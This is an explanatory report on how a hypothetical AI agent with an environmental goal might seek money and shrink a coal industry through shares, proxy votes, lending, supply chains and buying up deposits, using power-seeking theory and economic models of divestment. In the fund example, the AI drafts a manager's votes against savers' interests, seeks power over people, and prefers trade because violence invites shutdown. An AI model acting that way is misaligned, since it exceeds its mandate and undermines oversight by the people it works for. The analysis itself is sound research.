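# Financial and corporate control as leverage for an AI with environmental goals

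## The scenario and the terms it uses

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has an environmental goal when it pursues, as an end in itself, the protection of ecosystems, species or nature as a whole. Most writing about dangerous AI goals concerns force, deception or escape from human control, but an AI could also pursue an environmental goal with money. Companies that mine coal, clear forest or trawl the seabed depend on shareholders, lenders, insurers, suppliers and customers. Whoever controls enough of those relationships can shrink an industry without physically hurting anyone and, mostly, without breaking the law. In this report, economic restriction means deliberately shrinking an industry by withholding capital, supplies, purchases or permission to produce.

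In this hypothetical scenario, developers build an AI agent, a system that makes plans and carries them out with little supervision. It ends up with an environmental goal, either because they intended one or because training produced it by accident. They also manage to give it a rule against harming people. The agent can trade, or it works for a fund, a bank or a purchasing department that can. The rule would forbid sabotaging a mine, because that would endanger the miners, but apparently not buying the mining company's shares.

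Developers could conceivably give an AI an environmental goal on purpose. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, urges them to treat the integrity and limits of ecological systems as first-class design constraints, and cites analyses in which only 16–26% of AI ethics guidelines explicitly address non-human life, sustainability or ecosystems. But that proposal concerns AI that helps societies make decisions, which is very different from an autonomous investor. A model can also voice concern for nature without having an environmental goal. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) uses the word "greenwashing" only for models that voice such concern and drop it under pressure.

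### A goal for nature and a rule about people

Environmental goals of this kind are holistic, meaning that they value wholes and not only the people or animals within them. The classic statement is the land ethic that Aldo Leopold, an American forester and ecologist, set out in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). Leopold judged an act right when it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the "biotic community", which includes soils, waters, plants and animals, including humans. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott took this further in a 1980 essay, "Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair", arguing that the value of individual members should be measured by the good of the community. This makes it easy to defend culling deer to save a hillside and, on the face of it, culling people too. The animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan drew that consequence in *The Case for Animal Rights*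 (1983). He argued that if a rare wildflower contributes more to the biotic community than one more human being does, the holist has no ground for sparing the human, and he called the view "environmental fascism". Callicott later retreated, holding that the land ethic adds to our older duties to other people and does not cancel them.

One way to build that retreat into an agent is a side constraint, a rule that limits how the agent may pursue its goal, whatever good would come of breaking it. The term comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick contrasted side constraints with a goal of minimising harm, which might lead an agent to injure one person to prevent five injuries, something a side constraint would forbid. A side constraint also differs from a heavy penalty, because an AI that merely counts each human death as a very large loss will still accept one for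 enough saved rainforest. What the constraint forbids depends on what counts as harm, which is much harder to decide for a job lost because an investor closed a mine than for an explosion.

### Why such an AI would seek money

The argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek money goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His example in a March 2008 talk, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), was a robot built only to play chess. The robot would try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with nearly every goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that it would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. The paper also lists ways a system might take resources from others: trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder. A rule against harming people excludes murder and most of the other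 methods but allows trade, so an AI under such a rule is, if anything, more likely than an unconstrained one to turn to the stock market.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues for two theses. The first is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so great intelligence does not guarantee human values or rule out environmental ones. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom adds that an agent competing with others of similar power may find that acquiring more resources is not worthwhile. This qualification is relevant to financial markets, where an AI would face many such competitors.

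Later writers grouped these intermediate aims under the word "power". *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) borrows Joseph Carlsmith's definition of power as, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, with money as the first example. Bales then separates power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. The convergence argument is about power-to, which one party can gain without another losing it. But power-to can turn into power-over, and Bales notes that AI systems might use economic leverage on people without any force. An AI would have a selfish reason to prefer this, since violence invites retaliation and attempts to shut it down, while trade gives people a stake in the AI's survival. How much power an AI seeks depends on the scope of its goal. An AI asked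 for one stock tip needs few resources, whereas one with the very broad goal of protecting the biosphere indefinitely has no obvious point at which it has enough.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made the most detailed objection. He argues that showing something would help an agent achieve a goal does not show that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) observes that money serves many human goals, but most people do not rob banks, even when they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Several researchers have tried to supply the missing step with mathematical proofs, known as power-seeking theorems. Thorstad (2024) argues against two of them in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

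One is a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, whose simplest version is a universe of regions filled with bits. An agent gains a unit of energy by burning a usable bit in one region, and can spend that unit to restore a spent bit in another. At each moment it values the universe at

U = Σ w(r) × n(r),

where n(r) is the number of usable bits in region r and w(r) is the weight the agent gives to that region. Suppose forests have weight 3 and towns weight 1. Burning a bit in a town loses 1 and restoring one in a forest gains 3, so the agent strips the towns for as long as there is something in the forests to restore. More generally, if the agent's concern for a region never exceeds some amount c, it will exploit that region whenever doing so gains more than c elsewhere. The arithmetic shows why the scenario needs a constraint and not just a weight on human welfare. Thorstad accepts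 the arithmetic and disputes its bearing. Designers choose the weights, and if they give the human region the largest one, the same theorem has the agent moving resources towards people. They could also add side constraints, or make the agent averse to risk.

The other theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), defines the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

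Here V* is the best total reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. Turner and colleagues proved that if the futures reachable from one state include a relabelled copy of those reachable from another, the first state has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among states. Money roughly fits this result, since an investor with a million dollars can do whatever a penniless one can, and more. Shutdown is the opposite extreme, a state that leads only to itself.

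But what holds for most shuffles of an agent's values may not hold for the agent itself. Someone who meets an old woman at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most shuffles of that person's values favour a crime, but Thorstad points out that this does not make a crime likely. Thorstad also shows that the result is easily reversed. If the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to enter it. The proofs don't establish what an agent wants power for. Thorstad remarks that they are equally compatible with an agent that wants to be in the best position to "save the whales".

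That remark applies directly to this scenario. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI agents in general will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The scenario requires only an agent that pursues one stipulated goal, for which money is clearly useful, by means its constraint allows. Thorstad grants that ordinary agents pursue money to some degree. The objection therefore leaves the scenario possible but removes any proof that it is likely. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion, finding "an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals but warning that it may predict little, because an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power until one knows its goals. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. An investor with a stake in a coal company has no such chance,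 so one has to examine the particular means to know what it would do and whether that would work.

### Four levers on one coal company

Calder Ridge Coal is an invented company that mines 20 million tonnes of coal a year. It has 100 million shares, each of which gives its holder part ownership of the company, a claim on profits and, normally, one vote. At $20 a share, the company's market value is $2 billion. An AI that wants less coal mined has four levers: wealth, shareholder votes, the allocation of capital and control of supply chains.

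Wealth is the bluntest form of leverage. The AI's side could buy Calder Ridge outright and close the mines for a little over $2 billion, including the premium sellers usually demand for a whole company. It would first have to get the money. Putting savings into a fund that tracks the whole market takes no skill and earns the market's return. To grow its money faster than other investors without taking more risk, the AI needs alpha, the part of a return that the market and common investing styles don't explain. Alpha is scarce because for every investor who beats the market, some other investor has to trail it.

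Influencing how shares are voted costs less than buying them. Shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board hires and fires the chief executive and approves large projects, including new mines. A 5% stake in Calder Ridge costs about $100 million. Its holder cannot outvote the other 95% but can propose new directors and look for allies. Many of those allies will be fund managers, firms that invest other people's savings. If a manager's funds hold 8% of Calder Ridge, the manager usually casts those 8 million votes on the savers' behalf, which is called proxy voting. An AI that drafted the manager's voting decisions could steer those votes without owning a share. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the terms "voice" and "exit" in 1970. Here, voice means keeping shares in order to vote and negotiate, and exit means selling them, or refusing to fund the company or buy from it.

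Exit works indirectly, through the third lever, the allocation of capital. When one investor sells Calder Ridge shares to another, no money leaves the company, but its cost of capital, the return that investors require before they fund it, may change. Suppose Calder Ridge plans a mine that should return 8% a year. The mine is worth digging if shareholders and lenders will supply the money at 6%, but not if enough of them refuse and the rest want 10%. Banks have more immediate influence because loans fall due. On $500 million of debt, a rise in the interest rate from 6% to 9% costs the company another $15 million a year, and a refusal to renew the loans could close it. Insurers matter too, because lenders seldom finance a mine without cover.

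Much of the human practice in this area is called ESG investing, which takes account of environmental, social and governance matters. ESG funds can have different purposes. One fund sells its shares in Calder Ridge because its manager expects carbon taxes to hurt the share price. Another sells them, or keeps them and votes against the board, in the hope that less coal will be mined. Only the second fund shares the AI's aim, and a high return for the first would not show that less coal had been mined.

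Supply chains are the fourth lever. Calder Ridge needs explosives, machinery and a railway, and it needs power stations to buy the coal. Suppose an AI runs purchasing for a power company that takes 4 million of the 20 million tonnes, and the AI switches the company to other fuels. If Calder Ridge then sells 3 million of those tonnes to someone who would not otherwise have burned coal, only 1 million tonnes of the cut remain. The other 75% is leakage, the share of a restricted activity that moves to other owners, places or suppliers. Leakage also reduces the effect of the other levers. For example, closing a mine can raise the coal price and make it more profitable for a rival to open a new one.

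People already use several of these levers on purpose. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, mention boycotts, strikes and buying in line with one's values, and expect competition to push firms into handing decisions about investments and suppliers to AI systems. If they are right, employers would give an AI with an environmental goal some of these levers without it having to seize them, and the decisions it was assigned would matter more than the $2 billion. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that economic power shapes policy, which in turn can create more economic power. With coal, policy could just as easily turn against the AI, since mines employ people and residents of mining towns vote.

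### What can count as evidence

Nobody has documented an AI pursuing a plan like this one. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a systematic review that found strong evidence of AI systems exploiting loopholes in their objectives but no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking, probably because the systems were not yet sophisticated enough. Such findings become outdated quickly, and this one did not concern AI systems acquiring coal shares.

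The evidence is therefore indirect. Economists have modelled what happens to a polluting company when some investors sell their shares and others stay to vote. The results depend on explicit assumptions, such as how many investors care and how easily others take their place. Banks, pension funds, activist investors and commodity traders have used the same methods in practice, and their records show the effects on share prices, loans and sometimes production, as well as how governments reacted. But these were people with mixed motives and limited patience, and an AI might be richer, faster or easier to switch off. Tests of AI systems address the narrower questions of whether an agent can make money in a market and whether models' choices favour nature when they invest or vote. Picking the greener fund in a questionnaire does not show that a model would spend years buying up a coal company.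 Studies of mine closures can measure lost wages and poorer health, but it takes moral philosophy to decide whether an investor who caused these by closing Calder Ridge would have harmed its miners in the sense the side constraint forbids.

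## Economic models of selling shares and voting them

Economists have modelled exit (selling shares) and voice (voting them) for human investors, who want a financial return and care somewhat about other people. An AI with an environmental goal might want no return and care about nature rather than people, so results that depend on the investor's motives may not apply to it.

### A model of clean and dirty firms

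*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares with voting them in a model with three dates. First, entrepreneurs found firms at a cost F each and raise the money by selling shares. Then everyone learns that the firms pollute, and each firm either stays dirty or becomes clean. Finally, the firms sell their goods and pay out the profits. A dirty firm does harm worth h, but so many people share the harm that no single investor notices it. A firm can avoid the harm by paying a fixed cost δ out of its profits. It makes the same quantity of goods either way, so its customers lose nothing.

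Cleaning up is worthwhile for society exactly when h is greater than δ, but even then selfish investors wouldn't pay for it. Broccardo and colleagues therefore give each investor a weight λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, on the welfare of others. Someone with a λ of 0.1 will give up $10 if other people gain more than $100. Such investors don't object in principle to owning a polluter and act only to change what it does. They care about everyone the decision affects, including the other shareholders, who lose money when a firm cleans up.

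The paper's example is the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 chose to release PFOA, a toxic substance, into the Ohio River rather than pay to incinerate it. Estimates from court documents put the cost of incineration at $19 million and the social cost of the pollution at $350 million. A worked example can use 100 hypothetical firms, each worth $100 million and each facing DuPont's choice, so that δ is $19 million and h is $350 million.

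### Why voting can reach the best outcome

Suppose the shareholders of one of these firms hold a binding vote on cleaning up. A vote matters only when it is decisive, so the model assumes that all shareholders vote for the outcome they want. An investor who owns a fraction s of the firm votes to clean up if

λ × [h − (1 − s) × δ] > s × δ.

The right-hand side is the investor's own loss. The left-hand side is the harm avoided minus the other shareholders' losses, weighted by λ.

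The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont at the time. Incineration would have cost the family $3.8 million and brought everyone else a net gain of about $335 million, so with a λ below about 0.01 the family would have preferred to pollute. Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision. Someone with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market owns roughly one hundred-millionth of every company. Incineration would cost this person 19 cents for a social gain of $331 million, so almost any λ above zero is enough to favor it. Voting on all 100 firms at once raises the personal loss to $19 and the social gain to $33.1 billion, which leaves the ratio unchanged. So if small investors of this kind hold 51% of the shares and have a λ of 0.001, all 100 firms become clean, even if everyone else is entirely selfish.

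Voting succeeds here for the same reason that taxation can pay for public goods. The majority's decision binds the minority, so nobody can leave others to pay. The same voters would reject a clean-up that cost $400 million, because they count their fellow shareholders' losses. But they must be a majority, so voting changes nothing if most investors have a λ of zero.

Voting also faces practical obstacles. Putting a proposal on the ballot costs money, which a small investor has no reason to spend, although a green fund could pay on behalf of many. In some companies, one owner holds most of the votes. Investors who would accept the loss from one firm may also reject the combined loss from all their firms if each additional dollar lost matters more to them than the last.

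### Why selling has a weaker effect

Now suppose that nobody votes, and a fraction μ (mu) of investors announce that they will hold only clean firms. Their selling lowers the price of dirty firms, and some managers clean up in order to win these investors back. Once this has settled down, clean and dirty firms must have the same share price, since otherwise more managers would switch. The results are

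price = F − μδ

clean firms = μN − μ(1 − μ)δ/a,

where N is the number of firms and a measures investors' dislike of risk. More exactly, a is the rise in expected pay-out per firm that would persuade the average investor to hold one more firm's worth of shares.

In the example, let a be $0.38 million and let 10% of investors divest. The price of a firm falls from $100 million to $98.1 million. A dirty firm's expected pay-out is still $138 million, so each remaining investor buys 5% more shares at the lower price. The divesting investors hold only clean firms, which cost the same as dirty ones but pay out only $119 million, so they hold 45% fewer shares than before. The result is 5.5 clean firms, not 10. If half of all investors divested, there would be 37.5.

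Few investors would divest anyway. With 10% already divesting, another investor in this example would join them only with a λ of at least 0.072. More generally, the model implies that nobody with a λ below three-quarters of δ/h, about 0.04 here, will ever divest. The investors with a λ of 0.001 could therefore clean up all 100 firms by voting but none by selling. In a shorter account of the paper, Broccardo and colleagues report that when λ is close to the levels seen in experiments, nobody divests unless the pollution is extremely harmful.

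Divesting investors also have a credibility problem. Once firms have cleaned up, dirty shares pay more for the same price, which tempts investors who promised to avoid them to buy them back. Exit can even make society worse off by pushing firms into clean-ups that cost more than the harm they prevent. In the model, this happens only if some investors value other people's welfare more than three-quarters as much as their own, which few people do.

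Exit can still achieve something where most investors are selfish and a vote would fail. Broccardo and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat people's values as fixed, whereas a divestment campaign makes news each time a well-known institution joins and may persuade others to care. Investors are more willing to divest when others are doing it, so one large fund's decision can sometimes bring in many smaller ones.

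### How far divestment raises the cost of capital

An older model, in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001), attributes the fall in price to risk sharing. Green investors in this model refuse to hold polluters' shares, whatever the effect. The remaining investors have to hold all of these shares, and they accept the concentrated risk only at a lower price. Because they pay less for the same expected profit, they earn a higher return, which raises the company's cost of capital. A polluter reforms when doing so would raise its share price by more than the reform costs.

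Schirnhofer (2010), in *The Effect of Tax financed Subsidies on Corporate Behaviour and Green Investment*, a Vienna thesis that Zechner supervised, sets out the numbers of the basic case. Half of all firms pollute, reform costs 5% of a firm's expected cash flow, and the cash flows of clean and polluting firms have a correlation of 0.5. If green investors make up a fraction G of all investors, these numbers give

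reformed firms, as a share of all firms = G × [0.5 − 0.667 × (1 − G)],

or zero if the bracket is negative. At 10% green investors the bracket is −0.1 and no firm reforms. The first one does so at 25%, when a polluter's cost of capital is about 9.5%, against 3.9% for a reformed firm. Even at 50% only one polluter in six has reformed. Doubling the cost of reform moves the threshold from 25% to about 60%. Heinkel and colleagues concluded that it would take more than 20% green investors to make any polluter reform, at a time when such investors controlled at most 10% of funds.

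Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, reduce the question to a short formula. Divestment widens the gap in cost of capital between targeted firms and other firms by approximately

M × D × g/(1 − g) × (1 − ρ²).

M is the market risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets. D is the targeted firms' share of the market's value, and g is the fraction of wealth held by investors who refuse to own those firms. The term g/(1 − g) therefore measures how much the divesting investors sell relative to the wealth of those who have to buy it. The correlation between the returns of targeted and other shares is ρ (rho). If the returns were perfectly correlated, ρ would be 1 and the whole expression would be zero, because the remaining investors would be willing to swap one kind of share for the other.

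Berk and van Binsbergen take M as 6% from historical returns. They get D = 27% and ρ = 0.93 from an American share index and its socially screened version, and set g at 2%, the share of mutual fund money in ESG funds. Then

6% × 27% × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0045%,

which they report as 0.44 basis points, a basis point being a hundredth of a percentage point. For Calder Ridge, whose planned mine would return 8%, this would raise the cost of capital from 6% to less than 6.005%, and the company would still dig the mine. Stopping it would take a rise of two percentage points. The formula, which is only an approximation, puts the necessary g at about 90%. Industry groups' highest estimate of g, about 33%, yields only about 11 basis points. In a 2025 summary, Berk and van Binsbergen say that socially responsible investors would need to account for over 80% of the market to have a significant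 effect.

The much larger effects in the model of Heinkel and colleagues come mainly from its inputs. The model uses a correlation of 0.5, which makes the last term of the formula 0.75, whereas a correlation of 0.93 makes it 0.135. Polluters also make up half of the model's market rather than 27%. Since large portfolios of clean and dirty American shares move closely together, the smaller estimate is the better guide to what broad divestment from listed companies would do.

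But the formula also assumes that everyone who isn't divesting is ready to buy. Many investors hold passive funds, which track a broad index and don't buy extra shares when others sell. *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025) models a market with such funds, in which green investors gradually drop the 50 most polluting of 500 companies. Green investors make up 5–15% of the total, and passive funds make up 50–90% of the rest. With few green investors and many active ones, the cost of capital of the worst polluters rises by 1–2 basis points, as in the earlier work. With many green investors and few active ones, it rises by 18–24 basis points. If polluters also share a large risk from climate policy, active investors want more compensation for holding them, and the rise reaches 93–136 basis points. That would stop a mine that was barely worth digging,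 but not the one at Calder Ridge.

The effect of divestment therefore depends largely on how many investors are willing to buy the shares that others sell. In most of these models, however, the effect is small at present. De Angelis, Tankov and Zerbib (2022), in *Climate Impact Investing*, calibrate another model on American data and find that green investors reduce emissions, but only to a limited extent given their current share of wealth. Their pressure grows when they expect stricter climate rules and weakens when future climate risks become more uncertain. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend two other uses of the money. The first is to fund clean projects that would otherwise lose money and so not go ahead. This achieves more than refusing to fund profitable dirty projects, which somebody else will fund. The second is to buy shares to vote them, or to acquire a majority and change the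 management, which takes less capital than divestment would.

### When the owner values only nature

None of these models includes an AI, so what follows is an inference from them. Suppose the investor is an AI that needs no financial return, can put much of its money into one company, and values nature but not human welfare as such.

Exit is still diluted, because the dilution comes from the other investors, whose motives haven't changed. If the AI sells only its Calder Ridge shares, others buy them and sell it shares in other companies, and in Broccardo and colleagues' model prices don't move. Avoiding every dirty firm would achieve more. Human investors who divest cut their holdings because clean firms pay less, but an AI that needs no return could keep its holdings as large as before. In the worked example, an AI with 10% of the market would end up with 10 clean firms instead of 5.5.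 It would also bear the full $19 million cost of each clean-up through lower profits, so this is closer to a subsidy than a boycott. The AI wouldn't be tempted to go back to dirty shares for their higher return, and other investors might find its promise easier to believe.

The result about large shareholders is very different for an AI with environmental goals. A human who owns 20% of DuPont may be too reluctant to clean up because $3.8 million is a lot to lose. An AI would count the loss as a cost only because the money could have protected something else. A concentrated stake would therefore give the AI influence without making it more cautious.

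Such a stake could also protect a clean-up from being undone. In the worked example, a firm that votes to become clean is worth $81 million, and a selfish bidder could offer $90 million, reverse the decision and own a firm worth $100 million. The bidder threatens to pay less to anyone who holds out. Small shareholders sell even if they care about the pollution, because one refusal won't stop the bid. An AI with more than half the shares could stop it simply by not selling. (American companies also have legal defences that make hostile bids difficult.)

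In some companies, an AI's votes would benefit people. Suppose slightly responsible investors hold 35% of DuPont, selfish ones hold 45%, and an AI holds 20%. If the chemical damages the river's ecosystem, the AI votes with the slightly responsible investors for incineration, and the proposal passes with 55%. Society gains $331 million, which it would not have gained if a selfish investor had owned the AI's shares.

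The finding that voting reaches the best outcome for society doesn't hold for the AI. That finding depends on voters who subtract the cost of cleaning up from the harm avoided. Broccardo and colleagues point out that if investors cared only about the harm, they would vote for policies that are too aggressive. This is a common complaint about activists who buy a few shares just to force a vote. The economists' analysis of exit doesn't change in the same way, because one small investor's decision to sell has almost no effect on other people's wealth. The AI departs further from the model than those activists do, because its goal gives no weight even to the harm that pollution does to people. It would vote for any measure that did more for nature than the same money could do elsewhere, whatever the measure cost other people.

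The consequences are more serious when the only way to stop the damage is to close the company. The model excludes this case by assuming that δ is less than F, so that a firm always prefers cleaning up to shutting down. A coal company may be unable to clean up. Suppose that closing Calder Ridge would cost its shareholders $2 billion and its miners, their towns and its customers another $1 billion, and that its pollution does $2 billion of harm to people. Investors who weigh everyone's welfare would keep it open, because closure would cost $3 billion and prevent only $2 billion of harm. An AI that controlled the vote would close it to protect the surrounding forest, leaving people $1 billion worse off. If the harm to people were $5 billion, the AI and the investors would both vote to close it. A rule against harming people would change the AI's vote only if lost wages and higher electricity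 prices counted as harm.

The AI could also do too little for people. If a factory's fumes made its neighbours ill but left ecosystems intact, investors with even a small λ would vote for filters that cost less than the illness, but the AI would have no reason to join them.

These errors matter only if the AI's votes decide the result. With 5% of Calder Ridge, the AI could propose closing the company, but a responsible majority would vote it down. To win, it would need a majority of its own, enough like-minded allies, or influence over other people's votes. An AI that drafted a large fund manager's voting decisions would have such influence, and the fund's savers would bear the losses. American fund managers must vote in their clients' best interests, and Broccardo and colleagues note that a narrow reading of this duty, limited to financial interests, already restricts socially responsible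 investors. It would also restrict an AI working for a fund, provided someone checked its votes. Broccardo and colleagues also expect founders who foresee such pressure to guard against it, for example by issuing shares with extra votes or requiring more than a simple majority.

The model probably makes closure look more effective than it would be, because its clean firms produce as much as before. A closed mine produces nothing, so other mines may increase their output to replace it, which is called leakage. If they replaced three-quarters of Calder Ridge's output with equally dirty coal, closure would avoid only $1.25 billion of a $5 billion harm. Customers would also lose less, since they could still buy coal, but the company's shareholders and the towns around its mines would bear much the same losses. Leakage would matter even to an AI that ignored those losses, because a vote to close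 Calder Ridge would defeat the AI's own goal if the new mines cut into richer forest than the old one did.

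## Buying resources and companies in order to leave them idle

If an AI outvoted the other shareholders to close Calder Ridge, they would bear much of the loss. It could instead buy the whole company, or only its right to mine, and leave the coal in the ground. The sellers would not lose money, and they would not have to share the AI's goal.

The best-known argument for buying resources to leave them idle is the economist Bård Harstad's *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (2012), which he wrote with governments in mind. In his model, a coalition of countries suffers from climate change and the remaining countries ignore it. If the coalition burns less coal, the world price falls and the others burn more. If it mines less, the price rises and the others mine more. Harstad cites estimates that 5–25% of a coalition's cuts are usually offset by increases elsewhere, and one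 long-run estimate of up to 130%, which would mean the policy increased emissions. He proposes that the coalition buy foreign deposits and leave them unmined.

### Why the cheapest deposits are the right ones

Suppose coal sells for $100 a tonne and burning a tonne does the coalition $40 of harm. A tonne that costs $95 to mine earns its owner only $5, so both sides gain if the coalition pays $10 to keep it in the ground. A tonne that costs $30 to mine earns $70, which is more than the harm it does, so the coalition is better off letting someone burn it. The cheapest deposits to buy are therefore those barely worth mining.

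Deposits whose costs are close to the price are also the ones that cause leakage. When the price rises slightly, the extra coal comes from them, because a mine with costs of $30 a tonne was already running. If supply and demand respond equally to price, the coalition in this example ends up owning every foreign deposit with costs between $80 and $120. It needs the ones above $100 because they would become profitable when withdrawing the others pushes the price up to $120. After that, a small change in price brings no new foreign coal onto the market, so the coalition can cut its own mining without anyone replacing the lost coal. Harstad proves that this outcome is best for all countries taken together, even though most of them never signed a treaty.

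In the proof, Harstad assumes that the coalition acts as a single buyer, that trading continues until no two countries could gain from another deal, and that the stock of deposits is fixed. He acknowledges that owners might search for new deposits, perhaps only to sell them to the coalition, and that the coalition might delay paying. A country that has sold a deposit within its borders also has a strong incentive to nationalise it. Harstad suggests leasing in such cases, so that the owner receives regular payments only as long as it leaves the coal in the ground.

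An AI investor would be in a weaker position than this coalition because it could not control how much any country mines or consumes. It would also be unlikely to own every deposit whose extraction cost is near the market price, so some leakage would remain. As with voting, an AI that valued only nature might leave more idle than is good for people, whereas Harstad's coalition stops buying when a deposit costs more than the harm that mining it would do to the members.

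### How much of a withdrawal is a real cut

For an ordinary buyer, the effect of a small withdrawal is approximately

fall in world consumption = amount withdrawn × d/(d + s).

Here d is the elasticity of demand and s is the elasticity of supply, so a 1% rise in price reduces consumption by d% and raises other producers' output by s%. Suppose d is 0.3, s is 0.6 and someone withdraws 1% of the world's coal. Each 1% rise in price closes 0.9 percentage points of the gap between supply and demand, so the price rises by about 1.1%. Consumption then falls by 0.33%, and other mines produce an additional 0.67%. Total consumption falls by only a third of the amount withdrawn, so closing Calder Ridge, which produces 20 million tonnes, would reduce it by 6.7 million tonnes.

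*Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) collected 21 estimates of the elasticity of oil demand and nine of the elasticity of oil supply. The averages, 0.33 and 0.42, imply leakage of 56%, meaning that other producers replace 56% of the oil withheld. The emissions saved also depend on which oil is withheld and which replaces it. A barrel from Canada's oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of greenhouse gas emissions (measured as carbon dioxide) from extraction to final use, compared with 520 for an average barrel. Retiring an oil-sands barrel therefore saves about 350 kilograms if average oil replaces the lost supply, but only 280 if other oil sands do. Emissions fell in nearly 99% of the paper's 1.53 million simulations, which is strong evidence against the common claim that someone else will always pump the oil.

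These figures apply only to wells that would otherwise have produced. Prest and colleagues point out that retiring an unprofitable well achieves nothing, because it would have closed anyway. This makes the cheapest deposits in Harstad's analysis risky to buy. Buying coal that costs $99 a tonne to mine is a bargain if the price stays at $100, but a waste if the price was about to fall to $95. The seller may also know more about the mine's prospects than the buyer does.

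Leakage also depends on geography. *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts* (2024) notes that many coal markets are not connected, which rules out international leakage between them. If Calder Ridge supplied power stations that foreign coal could not reach, foreign mines could not replace its output, but the local electricity supply would suffer more.

Leakage also shrinks when demand falls along with supply, as *Partners, Not Rivals* argues for government policy. Suppose the AI closed Calder Ridge and also got power companies to stop burning 20 million tonnes of coal. The price would not change, and total coal use would fall by the full 20 million tonnes. With the elasticities above, the closure alone would cut coal use by 6.7 million tonnes, and the fall in demand alone would cut it by 13.3 million.

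### Why the next deposit costs more

Each purchase makes the next one more expensive. A deposit that costs $90 a tonne to mine earns its owner $10 a tonne when coal sells for $100. If the AI withdraws 5% of the world's coal, the same elasticities imply that the price rises by about 5.6%, to $105.60. The owner then earns $15.60 a tonne, and the deposit is worth 56% more. Owners who hear that a rich buyer wants to close mines may hold out for even more.

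Governments have tried to limit this problem with closure auctions, in which coal plant owners name the payment they would accept to shut down and the government takes the lowest offers. *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts* recommends such auctions partly because they can win over a powerful industry lobby. An AI could copy the method, but competition between sellers would not stop the coal price from rising. Part of the cost would also fall on customers, who never agreed to the deal, because coal consumption drops only when some of them find it too expensive.

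### Purchases that people have made

Conservation groups have long bought things to stop others from using them. Buying land is one of the main tools of The Nature Conservancy, an American charity. Harstad also cites a 1987 deal in which Conservation International and the Frank Weeden Foundation paid $100,000 for Bolivian foreign debt with a face value of $650,000. In return, Bolivia agreed to protect almost 4 million acres of forest and grassland. The groups paid about 2.5 cents an acre, although this got them a promise from the government rather than ownership of the land.

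Leakage matters less for some of these purchases than for coal. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but a valley may contain a species that lives nowhere else. Protecting that valley saves the species even if the loggers move to another forest. An AI that cared about particular ecosystems could therefore get more for its money from land than from coal, unless the loggers moved somewhere equally valuable.

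Emission permits avoid the problem in another way, because no one can produce a replacement for a permit that has been retired. In the American market for sulphur dioxide permits, law students and environmental groups bought permits at government auctions from the 1990s and retired them. While the cap on total permits was binding, each retired permit kept a ton of pollution out of the air. But stricter rules later pushed emissions far below the cap, and by 2012 permits sold for less than a dollar. Retiring a permit then achieved almost nothing because, like an unprofitable well, it would probably have gone unused anyway.

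### American leases that require drilling

The US government leases out the oil and gas under much of its land, often very cheaply. In February 2016, the writer Terry Tempest Williams and her husband, Brooke Williams, paid $1,680 for leases on two parcels in Utah covering 1,120 acres, according to KSJD's *BLM Denies Energy Leases to Author Terry Tempest Williams* (2016). They had said they did not intend to develop the leases. That October the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), the agency in charge, refused to issue the leases and offered a refund. The couple appealed, and their lawyers argued in the Western Environmental Law Center's *Terry Tempest Williams & Brooke Williams appeal to Interior Board of Land* (2016) that the agency had punished them for "common industry practice".

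In an earlier attempt, in December 2008, a student named Tim DeChristopher won about $1.8 million of leases at a Utah auction without the money to pay for them. He later went to prison.

The BLM based its refusal on a clause in every federal oil and gas lease that requires "diligent development". The Regulatory Review's *The Perils of Use-It-or-Lose-It Public Lands Policy* (2021) describes similar rules for other resources. Ranchers with federal grazing permits must graze livestock, and companies that buy federal timber must cut it, typically within ten years. The economists Bryan Leonard and Shawn Regan argue that such rules keep conservationists out of the market and make the government sell too cheaply. Leases in Utah often sell for $1–2 an acre, but conservation and recreation groups in Wyoming and Colorado have been willing to pay over $150 an acre for government-authorised buyouts.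 Other economists reply that only the government can reliably keep land undeveloped, because private owners cannot be trusted to keep giving up the income from development.

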